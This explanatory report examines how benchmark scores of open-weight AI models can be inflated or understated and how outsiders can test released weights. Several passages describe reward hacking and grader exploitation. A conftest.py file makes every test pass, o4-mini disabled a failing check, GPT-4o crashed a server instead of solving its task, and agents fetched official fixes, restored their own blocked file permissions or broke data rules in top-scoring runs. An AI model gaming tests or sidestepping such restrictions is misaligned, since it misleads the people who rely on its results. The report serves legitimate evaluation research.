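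CAISI found far less cheating when it searched its own logs in 2025. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results for CAISI, report that looking up newer code produced a successful answer in only 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs, as a lower bound. OpenAI's o3 did this on 2 of 498 tasks, and CAISI found no cases for DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528. The benchmarks and prompts differ from Cursor's, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The models CAISI tested were also older, and Cursor saw Claude models' scores drop more as the models became more capable, which suggests that a low rate for last year's models is weak evidence of a low rate for this year's.

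An outsider with only the weights can detect this more easily than any other way of inflating a score, by running the model in both environments, comparing the scores and reading the transcripts. But the outsider can't tell from the weights which kind of environment the developer used for the published score.

### Graders that pass wrong work or fail right work

Even in a sealed environment, an agent may be able to interfere with the grading. CAISI saw several models try to edit SWE-bench's official test files, but this gains an agent nothing because SWE-bench restores those files before it grades a solution. However, the grading program leaves new files in place, and PyTest, the tool that runs the tests, automatically loads any file called `conftest.py`. Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley showed that a nine-line file with that name can change every test result to a pass.

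BenchJack is an AI agent that works out how a benchmark is scored, looks for weaknesses and writes a program to exploit them. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. It reported 219 flaws in all. The most damaging flaws were in benchmarks where the agent and the grader shared an environment, or where the grader relied on output that the agent could alter.

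Wang and colleagues showed that cheating is possible, but they did not show that any published score is false. BenchJack had the benchmark's code and an explicit goal of cheating, whereas a model taking the test is asked to fix a bug. Models sometimes game graders without being given that goal. In CAISI's logs, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as a real repair. In one of these, it disabled the check that was failing. On a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability to make a server stop responding, but it instead flooded the server with random data until the server crashed. Hamin and Edelman report tricks like this in 4.8% of the logs on that benchmark.

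Benchmark designers can repair some of these flaws. Wang and colleagues had a second agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack against it again. One round of patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds brought the share below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Patches fail when the agent and the grader run in the same environment, because the designer would have to rebuild the benchmark to separate them.

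Some benchmarks reward agents for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that an agent could pass tasks on τ-bench, a test of customer-service work, without taking any action.

Other graders have the opposite fault and reject correct work. OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. Most often the tests demanded details that the issue report never mentions. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a perfectly good repair that uses another name fails. (Wang and colleagues describe this audit as finding tests that wrong solutions could pass, which is nearly the reverse.)

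An over-strict grader lowers the scores of uncontaminated models, but it can raise the relative score of a contaminated one, because a model is most likely to produce an arbitrary function name if it has already seen it. The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks. If an uncontaminated model could pass none of these, its score could not exceed 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Much of the remaining difference between leading models could then reflect what they had seen in training.

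OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so if a model scores 80.3%, at least 14.4 points of its score must come from broken tasks. In 9.4% of tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was lax tests, which a model could pass with incomplete work. That leaves about 5 points from tasks with over-strict tests or with vague or misleading instructions. A model might pass some of these through luck or a good sense of the project's conventions. Given what Cursor and Poolside found on the same benchmark,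 some of the passes probably came from looking up the fix.

An outsider can find a bad grader with only the benchmark and no model. Running an agent that does nothing, or one that submits deliberately wrong work, quickly exposes a lax grader. Finding an over-strict grader requires programmers with time to read the tasks. To learn whether a particular model exploits the grader, the outsider has to run the model, read what it submitted and grade the work again in an environment the agent never touched.

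Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is impractical, so testers use another model as a judge. Researchers disagree about how well this works. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that a judge model was highly effective at spotting clear cases in programming tasks, and that extra hidden tests added little. Wang and colleagues regard such judges as easily fooled and unreliable. The disagreement is partly about which cases count, since *EvilGenie*'s claim covers only unambiguous ones. Poolside's judges also did well on known tricks, but its team expects them to miss new ones.

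### Luck and the best of several runs

The faults described so far would remain even if the test were repeated a thousand times. A score can also rise by luck, because developers rarely run a test often enough for luck to average out.

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of solving any task, and the test has *n* tasks. The result of one task has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is the square root:

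standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3% on 489 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The standard error is √(0.753 × 0.247 / 489), or about 2 percentage points. Doubling it gives a 95% margin of about 4 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 79%.

Suppose a developer runs a 100-task test five times and publishes the best score. If the model's true success rate is 50%, each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the published score would average about 5.8 points too high. The model hasn't changed, and the developer has reported a score it obtained.

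The real effect is smaller when every run uses the same tasks. The formula treats each run as if it drew new tasks from a large pool, so one run might get an easy set and the next a hard one. Reruns of a fixed benchmark don't have that source of luck. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 50 of the 100 tasks and always fails the other 50 scores exactly 50% every time, and picking the best of five runs gains nothing. In general, if *V* is the variance of the model's chance of success from task to task, the variance between reruns is

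(*p*(1 − *p*) − *V*) / *n*

*V* can't be negative, so the simple formula gives the most that luck alone can produce when the tasks succeed or fail independently.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs of Devstral-2 on 500 tasks, scores ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%, with a mean of 63.5%. The standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points, while the simple formula predicts 2.2. It was smaller because luck matters on only about 27% of the tasks. Over five attempts, Devstral-2 would solve 49.1% of all the tasks every time and 23.8% never.

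| Runs, with the best one published | Average excess with 100 new tasks per run, true rate 50% | Average excess for Devstral-2 on the same 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 2.1 points |

The best of Devstral-2's ten actual runs was 1.5 points above the mean, close to the 1.7 in the table. An excess of a point or two matters because developers often announce leads of that size. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a true 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each model, and a 1-point difference about 36.

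The upper bound applies only to reruns in which nothing changes. A developer who tries five prompts or harnesses and publishes the best result can gain much more, because some set-ups really are better. This isn't cheating if rivals get the same search, but Marie warns that they often don't. Choosing among versions of a model can also raise a score by more than the bound. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. Some companies could privately test many versions there and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten added about 100 points to a model's Arena rating.

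Picking the best of five complete runs is very different from reporting pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Pass@5 raises Devstral-2's score from 63.5% to 76.2%, and DeepSWE-Preview's from 34.4% to 52.9%. Agentica's model card, *DeepSWE-Preview*, opens with a score of 59.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which is higher than the researchers' pass@5 figure. Agentica most likely let the model try each task many times and selected an answer, and may also have used a better harness. That method is legitimate when the developer labels it, but the result isn't comparable with another model's single attempt.

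Selecting the best run also tends to select for cheating. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents with open-weight models improve a program that predicts flight delays. The agents broke the rules about which data the program could use in only ten of 312 runs, but those ten included the seven highest scores. Without them, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At that rate, a batch of 20 runs would have a nearly even chance of including at least one in which the agent broke the rules, and that run would probably score highest.

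The same experiment shows that keeping the best of several attempts can be worthwhile. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected the runs that broke the rules, chose the best of three programs on one set of flights and scored it on another, where it did better than a typical single attempt. But the selected result isn't good evidence of which model is better. When they compared two pairings of agent and model with three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

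An outsider who has the weights can run the benchmark ten times and check whether the published score falls within the range of results. A claim of 70% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent would look very odd beside ten runs that scored between 61.8% and 65.0%. Such reruns can show that a score is too high for the stated set-up, but not why. They would usually miss an excess of a point or two.

### Accident or intent?

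Nearly every kind of inflation can happen by accident. A company that collects public code for training will pick up SWE-bench fixes unless it filters them out. An agent can read a git history that its developer forgot to remove. CAISI's *Background* treats even the model's own intentions as irrelevant to judging a score, because a test that fails to measure the intended skill is invalid whatever the model intended. The developer's intentions still matter to anyone deciding whether to trust its next announcement.

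IQuestLab's error looks like an accident. The company had published the transcripts of its test runs, which let outsiders see the agent reading the history, and it probably wouldn't have done that if it were hiding a trick. It also lowered its own score afterwards. The companies that tested many versions on Chatbot Arena clearly did so on purpose, but the site allowed it, and they may have seen it as an ordinary way to choose a product. Deliberately training on the test answers would be much worse, but the resulting weights might look just like those produced by careless data filtering.

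Only the developer's internal records, including staff messages about a surprising score, could settle such cases. Poolside's staff investigated their 64% score because it looked too good, but a company that published the same score without investigating it could have released identical weights.

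## How can an outsider test the released weights?

Anyone with enough hardware to run a model's weights can test the model without the developer's help or permission. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 after its release in June, using nearly the same procedure. The steps are simple, but a mistake in any of them can lower the score and make the model look weaker than it is.

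### CAISI's procedure

1. Download the weights. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of the original 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its own users.
2. Load the weights onto GPUs, the processors that run AI models, and start software that answers requests. CAISI used cloud servers with NVIDIA's H200 and B200 GPUs, and added B300s for GLM-5.2.
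3. Apply the developer's recommended settings. These cover the system prompt, the context length (how much text the model can take in at once), the longest allowed answer, the level of reasoning, and the sampling settings temperature and top-p.
4. Reproduce a score that the developer has published. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, and later did the same for GLM-5.2 with GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026.
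5. Run new tests with a fixed harness and budget. CAISI used the simple ReAct agent that comes with Inspect, an open-source testing framework. It allowed a million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and on a set of hacking puzzles, and half that on SWE-bench Verified. For V4 Pro, it committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick them by their results.

The weighting in the last step keeps long conversations from using up the budget too quickly. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so its total input grows much faster than the amount of new text. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens, receives 400,000 new ones, and has a total input of 10 million including rereading, CAISI's formula counts 200,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens, which is just under the limit for SWE-bench Verified.

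An outsider can easily test a model with the wrong settings. According to NVIDIA's model page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), K3 was trained with its earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, so the test harness has to send that reasoning back with each request. A harness that deletes it to save space would test K3 under conditions it wasn't trained for.

Prompts can matter just as much. Z.ai recommends a template for mathematics problems that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks with the template, about level with V4 Pro, and 5–10% lower without it. A tester who missed the template would have wrongly ranked GLM-5.2 well behind. The template contains no mathematical help, so it probably raised scores only by making the final answer easier for the grader to find. Using it was reasonable,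 although it would favour GLM-5.2 if a rival also had a helpful template that CAISI didn't know about.

Reproducing a published score catches large mistakes but can miss small ones. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score for GLM-5.2 has a standard error of 2 points, so a fault that lowered the score by 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed. The questions are multiple choice and require no tools, so they don't test how the serving software handles tool calls. Adding AIME 2026 improved the second check, because competition problems need long chains of reasoning in which small errors can build up. A short agent test with a published score would be a useful third check.

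### Does lower precision lower the score?

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory and makes a model cheaper to run. It also rounds the weights, which could make the model worse.

Very large models seem to lose little performance when reduced to 4-bit precision. *QuantClaw* (2026) compared models at their usual precision with 4-bit versions on agent tasks, and models with more than 200 billion parameters lost less than 2%. GLM-5 improved slightly, probably by chance. However, *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites tests by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit versions lost only 1–3% on tool use but 10–15% on realistic applications.

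A final score can also hide damage from quantization. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), quantized agents made more failed tool calls on τ²-bench, a customer-service test, but their final scores did not change by a statistically significant amount. The benchmark tolerates ten failed calls per conversation, which was enough for the agents to recover. The same errors could do more harm in a stricter harness such as OpenHands. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise found little change in accuracy on Python problems, but the rate at which one model, Devstral, tried to use its tool fell from 42% to 27% or 21%, depending on the quantization method.

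The right precision for a test is usually the one the developer serves, as CAISI assumed for GLM-5.2. The choice is easy for Kimi K3, because Moonshot trained the model with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward and released it in that form. It is harder for DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a set of instructions for running the model, uses DeepSeek's own file on H200 GPUs but NVIDIA's 4-bit conversion on B200s. Anyone who follows the B200 instructions is testing NVIDIA's conversion and should say so when publishing the score.

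### Hosts and serving software

Many testers can't afford their own servers, so they pay a hosting company for each token. The host controls the model's numerical precision and often some of the settings, and it may change them without notice.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how much the host can matter. They asked agents to review large sets of files and checked whether the agents found planted defects. They ran two of the open-weight models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to different hosts. OpenRouter can switch hosts in the middle of a task, so the researchers fixed one host for each run and turned off switching.

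| Model | Host | Runs | Reviews that opened every file | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Baidu | 50 | 14 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Novita | 50 | 19 | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 50 | 19 | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Novita | 50 | 24 | 38% |

The 4-point gap for Qwen could easily be luck. DeepSeek's 19-point gap is harder to attribute to luck because it comes from 150 checks per host, although checks within one run aren't independent. The cause could be precision, a context limit or another setting that differed between hosts. A tester who used only Baidu would have rated DeepSeek V4 Flash much lower than one who used only Novita.

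*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) found a similar spread across 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest ranged from 41.5% to 51.0% in the results table, though the abstract puts the gap at 12.5 points. The six 8-bit versions averaged 9 points below the 16-bit ones. That difference is weaker evidence about the effect of precision than *QuantClaw*'s, because a host that sells a faster, cheaper version may have changed other things too. The spread in scores is still good evidence that a tester can't tell what is running from a model's name alone.

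Testers who run the weights themselves still have to choose the serving software. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that switching this software often changed accuracy by several points or more, with the largest effects in reasoning models. The order of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons, mostly because their scores were already far apart.

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) found that, with all settings equal, the choice of software alone produced an average variance of 0.00074, or a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Adding random sampling raised the variance to 0.00112 (3.3 points), and leaving each program on its own default settings raised it to 0.00190 (4.4 points). The defaults therefore account for about 40% of the final variance, which a tester can remove by entering the developer's settings explicitly.

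Moonshot has built a tool for checking hosts. It had received frequent reports of odd benchmark scores for its K2 Thinking model, as Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recounts, and traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. It then found that other hosts' results often differed from those of its own service. The resulting Kimi Vendor Verifier first confirms that a host enforces the right settings, and then runs five benchmarks:

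- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images
- MMMU Pro, which checks how the host prepares images for the model
- AIME 2025, whose long answers expose memory faults and precision losses that short tests hide
- a tool-calling test, which measures whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format
- SWE-bench, which Moonshot has not released as part of the tool because it depends on a separate test environment

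EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the tool-calling test, which sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot used and compares the responses with a stored record from Moonshot's service. The whole verifier takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 GPUs each, so it is practical to run before a large evaluation. Because it uses Moonshot's service as the standard, passing shows only that a host behaves like that service. The service could still be running weights other than the published ones, and Moonshot's benchmark claims could still be inaccurate.

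Gao and colleagues offer a check that needs no correct answers. They send 1,024 fixed prompts to a host and compare the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens with those from a reference copy. The similarity score is

*F* = 100 × (1 − *D* / *Z*)

where *D* measures how far the two sets of probabilities diverge and *Z* is a scaling constant. The 16-bit versions of gpt-oss-120B averaged 99.7 and the 8-bit versions 92.1. Someone with the weights could run the reference copy privately, which would remove the need to trust the developer's service.

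### When the harness fails and the model gets the blame

In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on 17 tasks and recorded everything that went wrong in the evaluation. Most of the tasks involved writing scientific workflows (chains of computing jobs). They found 82 faults in the test infrastructure that could have changed a score, and 41 of these first looked like failures of the model. Two language models classified the faults, so the exact count is open to dispute, but the two agreed well.

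In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question that the harness didn't recognise, and the harness ended the attempt with a score of 0.179 out of 1. After the researchers fixed the fault and reran the task, Claude scored 0.971. People are likely to investigate when a leading model scores surprisingly low, but they might report the same score from a little-known open-weight model without checking it.

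Harness faults can even create a statistically significant finding. To learn whether example files helped the models, Thareja and colleagues made the files unreadable and ran 48 paired attempts. Scores fell by an average of 0.095, which seemed to show that the examples helped. But in 13 attempts the agents read the files anyway, usually by restoring their own permission. When the researchers blocked the files properly, scores barely changed (+0.009). The original drop came from eight very low scores, and seven of those attempts had ended within two turns, before the agent wrote anything.

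As a precaution, testers can read the transcripts of the lowest-scoring runs and count runs that ended early separately from wrong answers. They can also check automatically for runs that produced no file or used almost no tokens, since those runs probably never tested the model.

### One harness for every model, or the best one for each?

CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent harness. A common harness makes scores easier to compare, because a higher score can't come from better tools. But it may suit some models poorly and understate what they can do. Choosing a suitable harness is a large part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. Smyth and colleagues instead ran each closed model in its own company's product, since that is how people use these models.

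*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tried both approaches on long AI research tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code, in their own companies' harnesses and in the independent OpenCode. Kimi's average over three attempts was 0.055 higher in Kimi Code than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5's was 0.019 higher in Codex. Kimi gained almost as much in OpenCode (0.046), so Claude Code probably suited it badly, rather than Kimi Code giving it special help. The models ranked the same in all three set-ups, and their best-of-three scores hardly varied.

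A model's preferred harness helps only if the tester connects it to the benchmark properly. Liu and Han mention a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Harnesses also differ in how many tokens they use, which matters when the test has a fixed token budget. According to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens. A tight budget would have lowered its score even further.

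*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published attempt at a common set-up. Its software can run any agent on any of nine benchmarks, provided the agent accepts a task and returns an answer through one simple function. The software starts hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours, and records every model call and its cost. The team ran nine models, including DeepSeek's open-weight R1 and V3, in 21,730 attempts for about $40,000.

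The researchers kept the harness separate from the benchmark, so they could change one while holding the other fixed. They planned to compare a specialised harness with a general one on three benchmarks, but dropped the customer-service comparison after finding that the specialised harness contained examples from the test. Specialised harnesses did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The general harness was usually cheaper.

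This is stronger evidence against relying on a common harness than *Beyond Final Scores* provides. However, the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help from specialised tools. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left the tested models' accuracy unchanged or lowered it, so a tester can't assume that the highest setting will score best.

Kapoor and colleagues also had language models search the transcripts for problems. Some agents looked up benchmark answers online, and others booked flights with the wrong credit card. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks examined this way, the agent hit at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles did not always cause the failure, but the figure suggests that the faults in the scientific-workflow study were not unusual.

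If money allows, it is best to test each model both in a common harness and in the best harness available for that model. The first test compares models under equal conditions, and the second comes closer to showing each model's full ability. If testers can afford only one, the choice should depend on the question they want to answer. A buyer who plans to use a particular tool should test the models in that tool. For someone worried about misuse, relying on a common harness is risky because attackers can choose whichever harness works best.

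### What does it cost to run a model this large?

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Each needs at least a full server of eight recent GPUs.

| Model file | Size | GPUs that can run it | Limits and advertised prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own | about 960 GB | 8 H200 | Context limited to 800,000 tokens or far fewer |
| V4 Pro, NVIDIA's 4-bit version | smaller than DeepSeek's | 8 B200 | Full context of a million tokens |
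| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 8 B300 | $54–72 an hour |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 16 B200 | Eight would be about 25 GB short |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 32 H100 | About $70 an hour |

The K3 requirements come from the hosting company Spheron and from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement by the makers of vLLM, a popular serving program. Spheron is also the source of the lower B300 price and the H100 price. Runpod, another host, charges about $72 an hour for eight B300s and tells customers to expect an hour of setup, mostly to copy the weights.

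For V4 Pro on eight H200s, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* limits the context to 800,000 tokens, while NVIDIA's instructions limit it to 86,016. Long agent tasks can exceed the smaller limit, and the harness then has to shorten the conversation. How it does so can matter a lot. With a much tighter limit of 20,480 tokens, Lewis (2026), *Same Model, Different Harness*, found that shortening old tool results and intervening when the agent stalled raised the number of solved SWE-bench Verified tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Testers with older GPUs may therefore underestimate a model unless they choose the harness carefully.

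SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives enough information to estimate the cost of a large evaluation. On agentic coding work, each B300 handled 6,083 tokens a second while serving every user at 50 tokens a second, so eight would handle about 48,700. At that rate, they would take about 14 hours to process the 2.5 billion tokens recorded by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which would cost roughly $770 at Spheron's price or $1,030 at Runpod's. SemiAnalysis assumes prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, less than half of what either host advertises, so its estimate of about $0.10 per million tokens is too low for most small testers. The actual bill would probably exceed the Spheron and Runpod figures, because K3 may use more tokens than the 2025 models did and idle GPUs cost the same while agents wait for programs to finish.

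Paying a host per token is often cheaper for a small test, but the tester has to trust the host. At DeepSeek's own prices, as listed by CAISI, the example task that used 492,000 weighted tokens would cost about $1.53. At that rate, all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks would cost about $770, or about $6,900 for the nine runs that Bjarnason and colleagues consider necessary to detect a 2-point difference.

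### What can a small team do?

The Rails Foundation, which supports the widely used web framework Ruby on Rails, hired the software consultancy Evil Martians to measure how well coding agents work with Rails (Evil Martians, *Rails Foundation*). *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) describes the first round, in which eight models each attempted 21 tasks three times. The tasks covered bug fixes, security problems and small features in a real application called Writebook. The 504 attempts cost $491 in total.

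Every model used the same minimal agent with a single command-line tool, and hidden tests determined whether its work passed. *Agents on Rails* (Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) describes the protections in its harness, which is now open source. Before grading, the harness restores the test files and the program that runs them, which undoes any tampering by the agent. It also blocks internet access as soon as the agent starts work. This is a sensible precaution, since Liu and Han had to discard early runs in which DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

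Kimi K3, an open-weight model, passed 57 of 63 attempts (90%), one fewer than Claude Opus 5, the best closed model on these tasks. GLM-5.2 passed 67% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 65%. Because three attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, Kryukov and Petrov advise readers to treat each score as 21 observations, with about 5 points of noise either way. The difference between two scores therefore has noise of about 7 points (5 × √2). By that measure, K3 and Opus 5 are tied, and K3's 24-point lead over GLM-5.2 is very unlikely to be luck.

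K3's 6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less convincing, partly because of noise and partly because the models ran at different reasoning levels. The team used each provider's default, which was the maximum for K3 but only medium for Sol. When they raised the level for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, its score went from 73% to 89%. Sol might also catch up with K3 at a higher level.

An accidental repeat suggests that the scores are fairly stable. The team tested an anonymous model called ox-alpha, which passed 52 of 63 attempts. It turned out to be Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash, and it passed 52 again when the team reran the full set under its real name. The second set cost $3.31, according to Ruby on Rails (2026).

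The evaluation covers only one application, and the team accessed at least some models through OpenRouter, so differences between hosts may have affected the scores. The evaluation is much more open than most. The team published 792 complete runs, with every command and code change, so anyone can look for harness faults or regrade the work. But publishing the runs also put working solutions on the public web, where developers may collect them as training data, so the 21 tasks will probably become a less reliable test of future models.

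## How are many test results turned into months behind the frontier?

An outside tester produces dozens of scores, but policymakers and buyers often want a single figure for the capability lag, the number of months an open-weight model is behind the best closed ones. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. The same month, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models 4 months behind on average. Both figures can be right, because the two organisations used different tests, weighted them differently and had different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

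### CAISI's ability scale

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which statisticians developed to compare people who take exams. AI models take the place of the students, and benchmark tasks take the place of the questions. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

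A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. This is the one-parameter version of item response theory, which describes each task only by its difficulty. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

The abilities and difficulties are unknown at the start, so a program adjusts all of them together until the formula fits the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

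The models don't all have to attempt the same tasks. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of its hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, and used the fitted values to estimate a score of 32% for the whole set. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) estimated Kimi K3's hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, though with a wider margin of error.

CAISI reports ability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by 10, as in chess ratings. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 90% chance means odds of 9. Only differences in points matter, because adding the same amount to every model's ability and every task's difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

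V4 Pro has 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are higher by a factor of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance (14/15) of solving it. The same 460-point gap gives a different percentage-point difference on easier and harder tasks.

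| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The benchmark scores differ by less than you might expect from this table. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about 4.4 times V4 Pro's. Part of the reason is that benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro had a 5% chance on half the tasks and a 95% chance on the rest, it would average 50%, and GPT-5.5 would average only 71%, even with 14 times the odds on every task.

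*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that, unlike the exams statisticians built these tools for, AI benchmarks have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, whose abilities may also fall into clusters. CAISI estimated each task's difficulty from the results of at most 35 models.

### From ability to a date

To express a gap in ability as time, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and looks for an earlier US model of similar ability. For V4 Pro, that was GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro 260 days later, on April 24, 2026.

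CAISI also fits one straight trend line to the leading US models and another to the leading Chinese ones, counting a model as leading if its ability is higher than that of every earlier model from the same country. The horizontal distance between the lines is the typical lag, again roughly 8 months. This compares countries, but it comes close to comparing closed models with open ones because the strongest Chinese models have mostly been open-weight.

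GPT-5.5 came out a day before V4 Pro, so the 460 points between them represent about 8 months of US progress, or nearly 60 points a month. At that pace, the margin of error of 28 points either way in V4 Pro's estimated ability is only about half a month. That margin doesn't include the effect of choosing different tests, which could be much larger.

### Do three benchmarks decide CAISI's result?

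CAISI lists nine benchmarks for V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 leads by 33 to 39 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by no more than 7 points on the other six. V4 Pro narrowly beats Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine, yet its ability score is 199 points lower than Opus 4.6's. A critic can reasonably object that those first three benchmarks drive the 8-month figure.

The weighting adds to their influence. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. Among the nine listed benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 is the only one for abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive-Diamond the only one for hacking, so each counts for a fifth of the total. Each of the three mathematics tests counts for a fifteenth. (The full calculation used 16 benchmarks, so the true weights may be somewhat different.)

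With these weights, GPT-5.5's average lead on the nine benchmarks is 20 percentage points, and about 18 of those come from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. If every benchmark counted equally, the average lead would be 14 points. Without those three benchmarks, it would be 4 points. Averaging percentages is cruder than fitting abilities, but it shows how much the result depends on a few tests.

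CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which is a good reason to doubt that it went looking for tests V4 Pro would fail. But the commitment doesn't settle whether abstract puzzles should get as much weight as all of software engineering.

A better defence of the result is that four of the other six tests were too easy to separate the models. GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100% on GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics tests, and V4 Pro scored between 90% and 97%. Testers learn most about a model's ability from tasks that it solves about half the time. In the one-parameter formula, the information from a task is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving it, which gives 0.25 at 50% but only 0.04 at 96%. Harder tests therefore influence the fitted abilities more, as they should when the purpose is to tell strong models apart.

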